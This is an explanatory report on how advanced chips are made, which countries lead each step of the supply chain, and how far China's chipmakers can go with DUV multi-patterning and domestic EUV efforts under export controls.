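# National differences in chipmaking capability and China's progress in chipmaking equipment

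## How chips are made and which countries do each step

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are electronic switches, and the wiring that connects them. The chips that train and run large AI models are among the hardest to make, and no country makes them alone. American companies design most of them, using American software. Factories in Taiwan make most of the processors, South Korean companies make most of the memory, and the machines they use come mainly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. China has companies at every step. They are strong in older kinds of chips and in packaging but weaker in the most advanced technology, though analysts disagree about how much weaker.

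The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed the whole chip supply chain and found the United States and its allies ahead in nearly every part (CSET, 2021). CSET's data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), maps the chain company by company. ETO's *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain* counts 274 companies, in North America, Europe and East Asia. According to ETO's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, firms from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea together dominate most stages.

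### Design

Blackwell, a processor for AI data centres, illustrates the process. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, designs it. Nvidia's engineers use a specialised programming language to describe what the circuit should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns the description into a layout of transistors and wires, and simulates the result before anyone pays to build it. Nobody could do this by hand, because a die (one piece of silicon cut from a wafer) holds billions of transistors.

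Two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, lead in EDA, followed by Germany's Siemens. In May 2025 the US government told EDA firms that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

American companies also lead in chip design itself. AMD competes with Nvidia, and Broadcom helps firms such as Google design their own AI chips. In China, the leading designer of AI chips is Huawei, with its Ascend series. According to Evertiq (2025), an electronics trade publication, design and design software are among the weakest parts of China's chip supply chain, while assembly, testing and packaging are the strongest.

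Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the finished layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Blackwell and most of the world's leading AI processors. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also manufacture advanced chips. China's most advanced foundry is SMIC, on which Huawei increasingly depends.

### Building the circuit, layer by layer

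The foundry starts from a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. Wafer makers grow the silicon as a long cylindrical crystal, slice it and polish the slices until they are extremely smooth. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, lead this business.

The factory, or fab, then builds up the chip in dozens of layers, repeating much the same cycle for each one. The first step is deposition, in which a machine coats the wafer with a thin film of material that may conduct electricity or block it. For the most delicate films, the machine adds material one layer of atoms at a time, a method called atomic layer deposition.

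A second machine spreads photoresist, a liquid that changes chemically under light, over the film. In the common "positive" kind, light makes the resist soluble, so a developer washes away the exposed parts and leaves the rest. The main suppliers of photoresist are Japanese chemical companies, including JSR and Fujifilm.

Lithography creates the pattern. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that carries the design of one layer, and its lenses or mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the resist. The machine exposes one small field of the wafer, then moves the wafer and exposes the next. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Most of the demanding layers today need one of two kinds of machine. Immersion DUV (deep-ultraviolet) machines use 193-nanometre light, with water between the lens and the wafer. EUV (extreme-ultraviolet) machines use 13.5-nanometre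 light and print the finest layers of the most advanced chips. Where a DUV machine cannot print a dense layer in a single exposure, the fab can split the pattern and print it in several steps, a technique called multi-patterning. Each extra pass takes more time and adds a chance of error.

Only ASML, of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. Two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, sell older types of lithography machines. ASML relies on many suppliers. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make the optics and the lasers respectively, and Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, makes the light source. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia for *Can China build its own ASML?* that people who work on the light source mostly do not know how the optics work, because the fields are so different. That spread of knowledge is one reason EUV machines are hard to copy.

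After exposure and developing, an etching tool cuts the pattern into the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Wet etching uses liquid chemicals, while dry etching uses reactive gases and matters more for advanced chips because it gives closer control over the shape of the cut. At certain layers, the fab also fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. This step, called ion implantation, helps form the transistors. Cleaning tools remove leftover resist and stray particles. Polishing tools grind the surface flat dozens of times per wafer so that each new layer starts from an even base. Between these steps, inspection tools measure the patterns and look for defects, because an unnoticed fault in one layer wastes all the work on the layers above.

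A 7 nm chip takes more than 1,000 processing steps, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a handbook from MKS, an American supplier to toolmakers. Li (2023) writes in ASML's guide *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* that the whole process, from design to production, can take over three months.

A fairly small group of companies sells chipmaking machines, and fabs in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China have largely bought from the same ones.

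| Type of tool | Leading makers | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | NAURA, Piotech, AMEC |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) | SMEE |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, NAURA |
| Polishing | Applied Materials (US); Ebara (Japan) | Hwatsing |
| Cleaning | SCREEN (Japan); Lam Research (US) | NAURA |
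| Inspection | KLA (US); Lasertec (Japan) | Skyverse |
| Testing | Advantest (Japan); Teradyne (US) | Hangzhou Changchuan, AccoTEST |

A name in the right-hand column means that a Chinese company sells such a tool, not necessarily that the tool is as good as foreign ones. Still, Chinese companies have quickly expanded the range of tools they sell. Industry executives told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that SMIC and the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC had replaced foreign machines with domestic ones in etching, deposition, polishing and measurement, but not in lithography. CSET found much the same pattern in toolmakers' sales up to 2024, except that Chinese firms also sold almost no tools for atomic layer deposition.

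### Memory, packaging and test

TSMC now has a wafer covered with identical processor dies. Testers touch fine probes to each die and mark the ones that fail, then a saw cuts the wafer apart. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, so a die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres. Nvidia gets past that limit by joining two large dies in each Blackwell processor.

The processor must also receive large amounts of data quickly. Ordinary computer memory sits some distance away on a circuit board, and the few wires that reach it cannot carry enough. AI chips therefore mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM makers take dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, then thin them, stack them and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, lead in HBM, followed by Micron of the United States.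 CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is increasing its own production. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, considers HBM supply the main limit on how many AI chips Huawei can make in 2026.

Packaging brings the parts together. In a Blackwell, two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very dense copper wiring and usually no transistors. Thousands of short connections through the interposer link the processor to the memory. The interposer sits on a substrate, which connects it to the circuit board, and a metal lid carries away heat. TSMC does this work itself for its most demanding customers. For simpler packages, chip companies use specialists such as ASE in Taiwan, Amkor in the United States and JCET in China.

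Chinese firms were never far behind in packaging and testing. CSET counts four of them among the world's ten largest contractors for this work by revenue in 2024. But conventional packaging is less demanding than the kind Blackwell needs. When a package holds two large processors and eight memory stacks, one bad joint can ruin all of them, so a packaging company must reach very low failure rates before the product is worth making. After packaging, a final round of testing sorts the finished chips by speed and rejects those that fail.

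### Nodes, yield and capacity

The industry sorts manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, and names them in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm. The numbers once matched the size of a part of the transistor, but they are now labels, and two companies may use the same one for quite different processes. Transistor density is a better way to compare processes. Epoch AI gives about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for N3P, a TSMC process of the 3 nm generation, and 113 million for N+3, SMIC's third generation of 7 nm-class manufacturing. A denser process fits more computing into the same area and usually uses less energy per operation.

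Most chips don't need such fine features. Cars, household appliances and industrial machines mostly use chips made on mature nodes, roughly 28 nm and older. Bresnick (2026) notes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Chinese manufacturers are increasingly competitive at these nodes, but that China still depends on foreign firms for advanced lithography and lags in design. The significance of news about a Chinese chip factory can therefore vary greatly by node.

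Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. It suffers from the number of steps and from the size of the die. If each of 1,000 steps spoiled one die in a thousand, only about 37 dies in 100 would survive to the end. If each step spoiled one in ten thousand, about 90 would. Size matters because a larger die offers a bigger target for stray defects. Where defects fall at random, the simplest model gives the yield as

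Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres.

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies, because many of the dies in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, while the new chip relies much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

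If we assume, for illustration, one fatal defect for every five square centimetres, the formula gives a yield of about 26% for the large dies and 45% for the small ones. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 80 large dies or 143 small ones, after allowing for the partial dies lost at its round edge. The fab would therefore get about 21 good large dies or 64 good small ones per wafer, for about the same money. Actual figures will differ, because foundries keep their defect rates secret and designers can rescue some flawed dies by switching off the damaged part.

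Wafer capacity is the number of wafers a fab can process in a month. The number of chips the fab can supply is that capacity times the dies per wafer times the yield, divided by the dies per chip, provided there is enough memory and packaging goes well. At the assumed defect rate, 10,000 wafers a month would give about 320,000 two-die chips with the small dies and a third as many with the large dies. Capacity also depends on the manufacturing process. A fab that relies on multi-patterning sends each wafer through the same machines more often, so it finishes fewer wafers with the same equipment.

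Making one working chip is very different from making millions at a profit. A single working chip shows that the process can work, perhaps on only one die in fifty and with engineers watching every step. A business needs a high yield month after month, from machines that rarely stop, at a price customers will pay. Getting there can take years even for the strongest companies. ASML shipped its first sample EUV machines in 2006, but according to Nikkei Asia, TSMC and Samsung did not make their most advanced chips with EUV machines until 2019.

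Profit constrains chipmakers less in China than elsewhere, though. Nikkei Asia reported that SMIC and CXMT lost significant yield in trials of domestic tools but continued the trials. An engineer at NAURA said that chipmakers share data and settings from their foreign machines so that Chinese toolmakers can tune their own. Public money helps pay for this. The third phase of China's national chip fund, which began in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) in government backing. A government that can't count on buying chips abroad may find them worth making even at losses that would bankrupt a company in a free market, so estimates that ignore this may underestimate China's output.

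### Export controls and the argument about China

Export controls are government rules that ban sales abroad or require a licence for them, and since 2019 they have reached one step of this chain after another. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. After American lobbying, it let the licence expire on 30 June 2019, as Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reported. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Japan required licences for exports of advanced tools to any country from 23 July 2023, according to a translation in CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September 2023. The Dutch government extended it to more DUV machines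 in September 2024 and to some measuring and inspection tools in April 2025. The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) describes the April change as a licence requirement, not a ban. The US closed gaps in its chip rules in October 2023 and extended them to HBM, packaging tools and 140 more organisations in December 2024. Since then it has loosened some controls and tightened others. The Trump administration abandoned a planned worldwide licensing system for AI chips in May 2025 and, according to Global Trade Alert, eased licence review for some advanced chips in January 2026. A September 2025 rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies is suspended until 10 January 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the US began to require licences for AI chips bound for data centres, anywhere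 in the world, that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The MATCH Act, still a bill in Congress in early December 2026, would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies have matched American controls on tools and, if they have not, would extend those controls to the allies' own equipment. The Dutch government is fighting the bill, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China also has export controls, but it has suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

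Both supporters and critics of these rules cite China's progress, but their evidence often measures different things. Bresnick puts the computing capacity of Huawei's newest chips in 2026 at less than 1% of what several American competitors produce. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, counting every Ascend chip, including those with stockpiled foreign parts. Sales figures lag behind what engineers can build, as CSET warns about its own data, and examining a chip under a microscope shows how it was made but not how many others were discarded. The companies that could settle some of these questions seldom do, and Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and SMEE did not respond to Nikkei Asia's requests for comment.

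## What engineering calculations say can be made without the most advanced lithography machines

China cannot buy EUV machines, but its chipmakers own many immersion DUV machines. How far those machines can take them is partly a question of optics, and nobody disputes the optics. The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × λ / NA

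Engineers treat the pattern as parallel lines separated by gaps of the same width. The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is the width of a single line. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. k1 covers everything else, such as the angle at which light strikes the mask and the quality of the resist. Engineers can lower k1, but only to 0.25, which ASML gives as the physical limit. A good fab can work at about 0.28.

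| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.28 | Half-pitch at the limit, k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 40 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 11.5 nm | 10 nm |
| Newest EUV ("High NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 6 nm |

Published working limits are close to these. SPIE's *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law* gives 38 nm for immersion DUV, and HotHardware's *Intel Foundry And ASML Pass 1 Million Wafers On High-NA EUV Lithography* gives about 13 nm in practice for the 0.33 EUV machines.

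The water in an immersion machine raises the numerical aperture (NA). In air the NA cannot exceed 1, but water bends light more strongly and allows 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. Ehrlichman (2026) notes in *Accelerator-based lithography and the Induction Storage Ring Light Source* that the depth of focus shrinks with the square of the NA. Increasing the NA from 0.33 to 0.55 therefore leaves about a third of the depth, so the wafer has to be flatter.

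These half-pitches differ from the numbers in node names. imec, a Belgian research institute that develops manufacturing processes with chipmakers, puts the finest metal wiring of a foundry's 7 nm process at a pitch of 36 to 40 nm, or a half-pitch of 18 to 20 nm. For the next node, it gives a pitch of 32 nm, or a half-pitch of 16 nm. EUV can print both in one exposure. The smallest half-pitch immersion DUV can print in one exposure is at least twice as large, but a fab can use several exposures.

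### Printing one layer in several steps

The most direct method splits a layer's lines between two masks, so that the lines on each mask are far enough apart for the optics to print. The fab prints every second line, etches those lines into a hard film underneath, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then prints and etches the remaining lines in the gaps. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. Two perfect sets of lines would halve the pitch, but real layouts are more complicated than rows of lines, and *7nm lithography choices*, a 2016 survey in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, puts the gain at about 30%. Adding a third mask reduces the pitch further.

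Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) needs only one exposure to make the lines. The fab prints a row of temporary lines, called mandrels, and coats them with an even film. An etch that cuts straight down removes the film from the tops of the mandrels and the floor between them but leaves it on the side walls. Another etch then removes the mandrels. According to Semiconductor Digest, the thin walls that remain, called spacers, split the pitch. Each mandrel leaves two spacers, so the fab now has twice as many lines at half the distance. It then etches their pattern into the layer below. The film's thickness sets the lines' position, so the fab has no second set to align.

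Quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the spacer process, using the first spacers as mandrels for the second round. In *SAQP cost reduction*, Chen considers it the most likely method for pitches from 40 down to 20 nm. Immersion DUV can print a pitch of about 80 nm, which one round of spacers reduces to 40 nm and a second to 20 nm. Optics therefore does not rule out making 5 nm-class wiring entirely with DUV.

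Spacers form closed loops around the mandrels, but a circuit needs lines that start and stop at particular places, so the fab has to cut the loops. The cuts are small and close together, which makes them hard to print with DUV light. Harry Levinson, then at the foundry GlobalFoundries, told Semiconductor Engineering that he could make "nice lines and spaces" that way but worried about the cuts and contact holes. For a 5 nm-class process without EUV, imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* describes SAQP for the metal lines plus three more masks for the blocks that interrupt them.

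ASML counted 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm process using only immersion DUV and 9 using only EUV, according to Semiconductor Engineering. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV is so difficult*, a Samsung marketing director expected a 7 nm chip made without EUV to need 80 to 85 masks, up from 60 at 14 nm and 10 nm. Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, said in eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML* that some layers would need as many as 13 passes through an immersion machine. He said chipmakers would need EUV to make 7 nm chips cost-effectively.

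He was wrong about that, or at least too early. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion DUV in 2018. It introduced EUV only later. ASML's estimates are weaker evidence than a process that customers paid for, because they were forecasts from a company with EUV machines to sell.

In 2018 imec calculated that a chipmaker switching from all-DUV patterning to single EUV exposures for the critical layers could cut roughly 80% of the process steps but only about 23% of the wafer cost, because EUV exposures are expensive. An all-DUV wafer therefore costs about 30% more than one made with EUV. That is a serious handicap for a company competing on price, but a much smaller one for a subsidised fab.

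DUV may even be cheaper for some layers. According to a calculation on the industry site SemiWiki, DUV double patterning is much cheaper than one EUV exposure and uses half the energy, and even four rounds of DUV printing and etching use slightly less energy than EUV. Intel's Mark Phillips similarly said in 2016 that an EUV exposure had to replace at least three DUV masks to pay for itself. The disagreement with imec is smaller than it looks, because the comparison depends on how dense the layer is. Leading chipmakers still print many of their coarser layers with DUV.

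Time and accuracy are harder problems. Imec estimates that the extra steps can add days or weeks to the processing of one batch of wafers. Engineers need a very large number of batches to develop a process, so development also slows down. The patterns must also be aligned more accurately. SEMI, the industry's trade association, reported an overlay of 2.0 nm for ASML's NXT:2000i immersion machine, meaning that the machine can place one pattern on another to within about that distance. If two patterns are each 2 nm out of place in opposite directions, they are 4 nm out of alignment with each other, which is a quarter of the width of a line at a pitch of 32 nm. Spacers avoid some of this error, but in quadruple patterning the deposition and etching tools have to produce three different widths that match exactly. A fab that depends on multi-patterning therefore needs excellent deposition, etching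 and measuring tools as well as lithography machines.

Chipmakers with EUV also need multiple exposures at finer pitches. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, a single exposure at Intel on an EUV machine with a numerical aperture of 0.55 replaced three exposures on a 0.33 machine, and more than 40 process steps in all. Intel said in September 2026 that the 0.55 machines had processed over a million wafers, counting tests and research, and that it was using them in volume production for some layers of a laptop processor. Chinese chipmakers using multi-patterning are therefore trying to match a technology that is still improving.

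### Why a phone chip is easier than an AI chip

Extra steps add defects, which reduce the yield of large dies most. The simple yield formula, Y = e^(−D × A), assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer independently of each other. A die of area A then has D × A fatal defects on average, and e^(−D × A) is the chance that it has none. An immature process has more than the 0.2 defects per square centimetre assumed so far, which greatly widens the gap in yield between small and large dies.

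| Die area | 0.2 defects per cm² | 0.5 defects per cm² | 1 defect per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² (roughly a phone processor) | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 400 mm² | 45% | 14% | 2% |
| 665 mm² | 26% | 4% | 0.1% |

At one defect per square centimetre, a fab could still run a tolerable business making phone chips, but almost every large AI die would be scrap. The same formula gives a rough idea of how much multi-patterning lowers yield. If each of the 25 extra steps in ASML's comparison (34 steps against 9) adds only 0.01 fatal defects per square centimetre, the phone chip loses about a fifth of its good dies and the 665 mm² die loses about four fifths.

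A Chinese phone chip is weak evidence about China's ability to make AI chips. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), the chip teardown firm TechInsights found a production-quality phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process with DUV, but it expects low yields for the much larger dies of data-centre chips. Such doubts arise because, as Saleem reports in *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, SMIC gained density mostly in the wiring, where several patterning steps must line up extremely precisely or the yield collapses.

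The formula is crude, however, and mostly too harsh on large dies. Defects tend to cluster, so that one bad patch ruins a few dies several times over and spares the rest. A common correction is

Y = (1 + D × A / α)^(−α)

where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 2 and 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the 665 mm² die yields 14% instead of 4%. Designers can also add spare memory cells and connect them in place of broken ones. Switching off damaged parts works especially well on AI processors, which consist largely of identical computing units. Nvidia put 144 such units on the die of its H100 and sells the main version with 132 of them active. On the other side, the formula knows nothing of errors that affect a whole wafer at once, such as a misaligned exposure, and multi-patterning makes those more likely.

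If a finished wafer costs $10,000 and the fab has 0.5 defects per square centimetre and salvages no defective dies, about three of the 80 or so large dies on each wafer work. The silicon for a two-die processor then costs about $7,000, compared with less than $1,000 at 0.2 defects per square centimetre. A commercial foundry with the higher defect rate would lose its customers to a better one. But leading AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so a buyer who can't get them elsewhere might readily pay the extra cost. Low output would be a bigger problem than price, because 10,000 wafers a month would produce about 14,000 of these processors a month, compared with about 105,000 at the lower defect rate.

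These calculations are useful for finding limits and comparing costs, but they don't reliably predict what a determined chipmaker will tolerate when the state covers its losses. TechInsights itself thinks China might keep developing the process out of national pride, even without commercial success.

### How an EUV machine works

The alternative to multi-patterning is to build an EUV machine. The light source gets most of the attention. Inside a vacuum chamber, a generator shoots out about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. A laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A second, much stronger pulse, from a carbon dioxide laser, then heats the disc to over 200,000°C and turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma emits light at 13.5 nm. *FELs and the Future of Lithography* puts the source's power consumption at about one megawatt for 500 watts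 of usable EUV light. Black, Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for xLight, an American company developing a rival source, but Ehrlichman gives the same figure.

A curved mirror collects the light and sends it to the illuminator, a group of mirrors that shapes the beam and directs it onto the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with the chip's pattern laid over it in material that absorbs the light. More mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer. Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps the whole light path in a vacuum.

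Ordinary mirrors would not work either, so ASML's optical partner Zeiss builds each of its mirrors from more than 100 thin layers and polishes it until any bumps are smaller than an atom. If such a mirror were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be one millimetre high. Each reflection still loses about 30% of the light, so 1.4% would remain after a dozen reflections, close to Ehrlichman's estimate that about 1% reaches the wafer.

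This waste is why the power of the source matters so much. Resist changes only after it has absorbed enough energy, so a weaker source makes the machine slower. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, its first prototype system, released in 2010, delivered one watt. The company reached 250 watts in 2018, enough for 125 wafers an hour and the start of volume production, and demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) gives an eventual throughput of 400 to 500 wafers an hour, while heise online's *EUV Lithography* gives 330 for the version expected by 2030. A Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt prototype source in October 2026, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026).

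A powerful source must also run for months. The exploding droplets spray tin at the collector mirror, so ASML's machines pump in about 600 litres of hydrogen a minute to keep it clean. Chipmakers still have to replace the mirror from time to time, at considerable cost. Downtime also holds up the rest of a very expensive factory. In 2016, when the sources gave 80 watts, EUV machines were available only 70% to 80% of the time, less than the industry wanted.

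The light heats the mirrors and bends them slightly out of shape. These changes, measured in nanometres and thousandths of a degree, can spoil a chip, so actuators constantly adjust the mirrors to compensate. A defect in the mask's reflective layers can print on every chip, and the thin film that shields the mask from dust has to withstand the full intensity of the beam.

Resists raise a problem that better machinery alone cannot solve. One photon of EUV light carries 14 times as much energy as one of 193 nm light, so the same dose contains one-fourteenth as many photons. At 20 millijoules per square centimetre, the dose chipmakers wanted in order to limit costs, about 14 EUV photons fall on each square nanometre, against nearly 200 with DUV. With so few photons, random variation gives some spots too little light and others too much, causing broken lines and missing contact holes. In 2018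 imec found that a higher dose greatly reduced these failures, and its best resist for lines at a 32 nm pitch needed 45 millijoules. But at a given source power, doubling the dose doubles the time each exposure takes, so the fab needs a more powerful source to maintain its speed.

A laboratory that produces EUV light is still far from having a lithography machine. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, counts more than 100,000 components in each of ASML's EUV machines and 5,100 suppliers to the company. It calls the gap between making the light and building a commercial system "enormous". One advantage China has is knowing that tin droplets work as a source of EUV light, whereas ASML first spent time on liquid xenon.

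### Other ways to make the light

Researchers also considered alternatives to tin and lasers. A 2001 report, *Extreme Ultraviolet (EUV) Sources for Lithography based on Synchrotron Radiation*, describes a German government programme on plasmas made by lasers or by electric discharges, with a target of 50 watts. In a discharge source, a strong current runs between two electrodes through a thin gas or metal vapour. The current's magnetic field squeezes the gas into a hot thread of plasma, which emits EUV light. A discharge source doesn't need the enormous laser, but its electrodes wear away because they sit right beside the plasma. ASML chose laser plasma because it expected less downtime and more room to raise the power. Discharge sources are still useful where a few watts are enough, such as for inspecting EUV masks.

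Particle accelerators could in theory give far more light. Electrons moving at almost the speed of light radiate whenever a magnet bends their path. A single bend is hopeless for this purpose, since Ehrlichman calculates about 10 milliwatts of usable EUV light from one. A free-electron laser does much better. It sends the electrons through an undulator, a long row of magnets with alternating poles that makes them weave from side to side. The light they emit pushes them into thin slices, one wavelength apart, which then radiate in step. The power from such a slice grows with the square of the number of electrons in it. The wavelength is

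λ = λu / (2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

where λu is the length of one full period of the magnets, γ is the energy of the electrons relative to their energy at rest, and K expresses the strength of the magnets. Electrons of 750 million electronvolts have a γ of about 1,470. With a magnet period of 3 cm and a K of 1.37, the result is 13.5 nm.

The physics of free-electron lasers is well established, but chipmakers have had good reasons not to use them. Ehrlichman, an accelerator physicist, estimates that a conventional one would be about 80 metres long, cost more than $500 million and deliver less than 400 watts. To justify the cost, one accelerator has to supply many lithography machines, so a single fault stops them all. Such a stoppage would be expensive. Hosler, who favours the technology, estimates in *Brighter, Sustainable Light Sources for Moore's Law* (2024) that a large 3 nm fab brings in up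 to $3 million an hour. The usual solution is to build two accelerators.

xLight is the furthest along in the United States. Its accelerator would recover most of the energy from the used electrons and, on the company's own figures, supply 2 kilowatts to each of 16 lithography machines while drawing 8 megawatts. That would be four times the light of a 500-watt plasma source for half the electricity. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) confirms $150 million in federal money for a prototype in Albany, New York. The company plans to start using it in 2028, according to NIST, and was seeking another $350 million in June 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*. ASML is sticking with laser plasma, as Shilov (2026), in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, reports.

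Japan's accelerator laboratory KEK has a similar design for a 10-kilowatt source, which it estimates would cost $400 million to build and $40 million a year to run. It estimates that a one-kilowatt plasma source would cost $80 million to build and $60 million a year to run. By these estimates, the accelerator would cost half as much per kilowatt to build and one-fifteenth as much to run, but KEK's test machine made only infrared light when Shilov described it in *Japanese researchers testing particle accelerator for chipmaking*.

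In *Cavity-based compact light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography*, Chinese physicists He, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a smaller free-electron laser that uses a harmonic, a multiple of the light's basic frequency. Since the wavelength falls with the square of the electrons' energy, using the nth harmonic reduces the energy needed for a given wavelength by a factor of √n. The laser has not yet been built, but the team estimates from calculations that an electron energy of 330 million electronvolts would be enough to produce about 2 kilowatts of light.

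The best-known Chinese effort, associated with Tsinghua University in Beijing, is based on steady-state microbunching. Electrons circulate in a ring, and a laser keeps them in very short bunches so that they radiate in step on every lap. *Steady-State Micro-Bunching based on Transverse-Longitudinal Coupling* (2024) describes this as a promising way to produce a kilowatt of EUV light, but the bunches would have to be nanometres long, and in today's rings they are typically millimetres long. Researchers have tested the principle on a ring in Berlin. Ehrlichman points out that high currents spoil the bunching, while low currents produce little light. Tsinghua's project has reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing. Even if the new light source works, it will replace only the tin and laser used in existing EUV machines, and Chinese companies will still have to make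 the mirrors, masks, resists and the rest of the machine.

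## What market shares show about who leads

The country with the largest share of sales differs from one step of the chip supply chain to the next. The United States leads in design software. Synopsys and Cadence each had about 30% of world sales in 2024, and Siemens had a little over 10%. Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, had revenue of about $170 million that year, compared with about $6 billion at Synopsys.

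American companies also dominate AI chip design. Nvidia's sales to data centres came to $115 billion in the year to January 2025, while AMD said its AI processors brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Both have grown a lot since then. Sales are an imperfect measure because Google has put most of the AI chips it designs into its own data centres. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia avoids this problem by counting computing power instead.

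In memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron took more than 90% of DRAM revenue in 2025 and almost all HBM revenue. CXMT had most of the rest of the DRAM market.

Taiwan leads in foundries. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5%, Samsung's at 5.9% and SMIC's at 5.4%. Adding up the shares of the ten largest foundries by country gives Taiwan about 78% of the market, China 8% to 9%, South Korea 6% and the United States 3%. TSMC's lead is also still growing. Counterpoint Research, which counts slightly differently, reports that TSMC's share rose from 69% in late 2024 to 73% in early 2026.

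SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in one quarter, to just over $3 billion, so it may soon overtake Samsung as the world's second-largest foundry. That would be little evidence of its ability to make AI processors, because it could reach that rank while selling mostly older kinds of chips. TrendForce attributes the revenue growth to PC and notebook makers buying ahead of need, to orders for the supporting chips in AI servers, and to higher prices for flash memory.

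The percentages also depend on what counts as a foundry. Intel is missing from TrendForce's top ten because it makes most of its chips for itself. IDC (2026) also counts companies that make their own non-memory chips, and by that definition expects TSMC to have 44% of the market in 2026.

### The most advanced factories

Only three companies, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, make chips of the 2 nm generation for sale. Intel and Samsung reached the market first, in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Intel released the laptop processor Panther Lake, and Samsung released the phone processor Exynos 2600. The report forecast that the first device with a TSMC 2 nm chip would arrive in the third quarter. TSMC already had some 2 nm revenue in the second quarter because customers pay a foundry for wafers before their own products go on sale.

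Launching first doesn't put Intel or Samsung ahead. Both started with fairly small dies, which are less likely to contain defects, and both were making chips of their own design, so no outside customer had to accept the yield. Lapedus, in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*, called both companies' yields questionable in late 2025. In 2026 Counterpoint Research still described improving 2 nm yield as the main goal of Samsung's foundry business. Samsung does have some outside 2 nm orders, including from Tesla.

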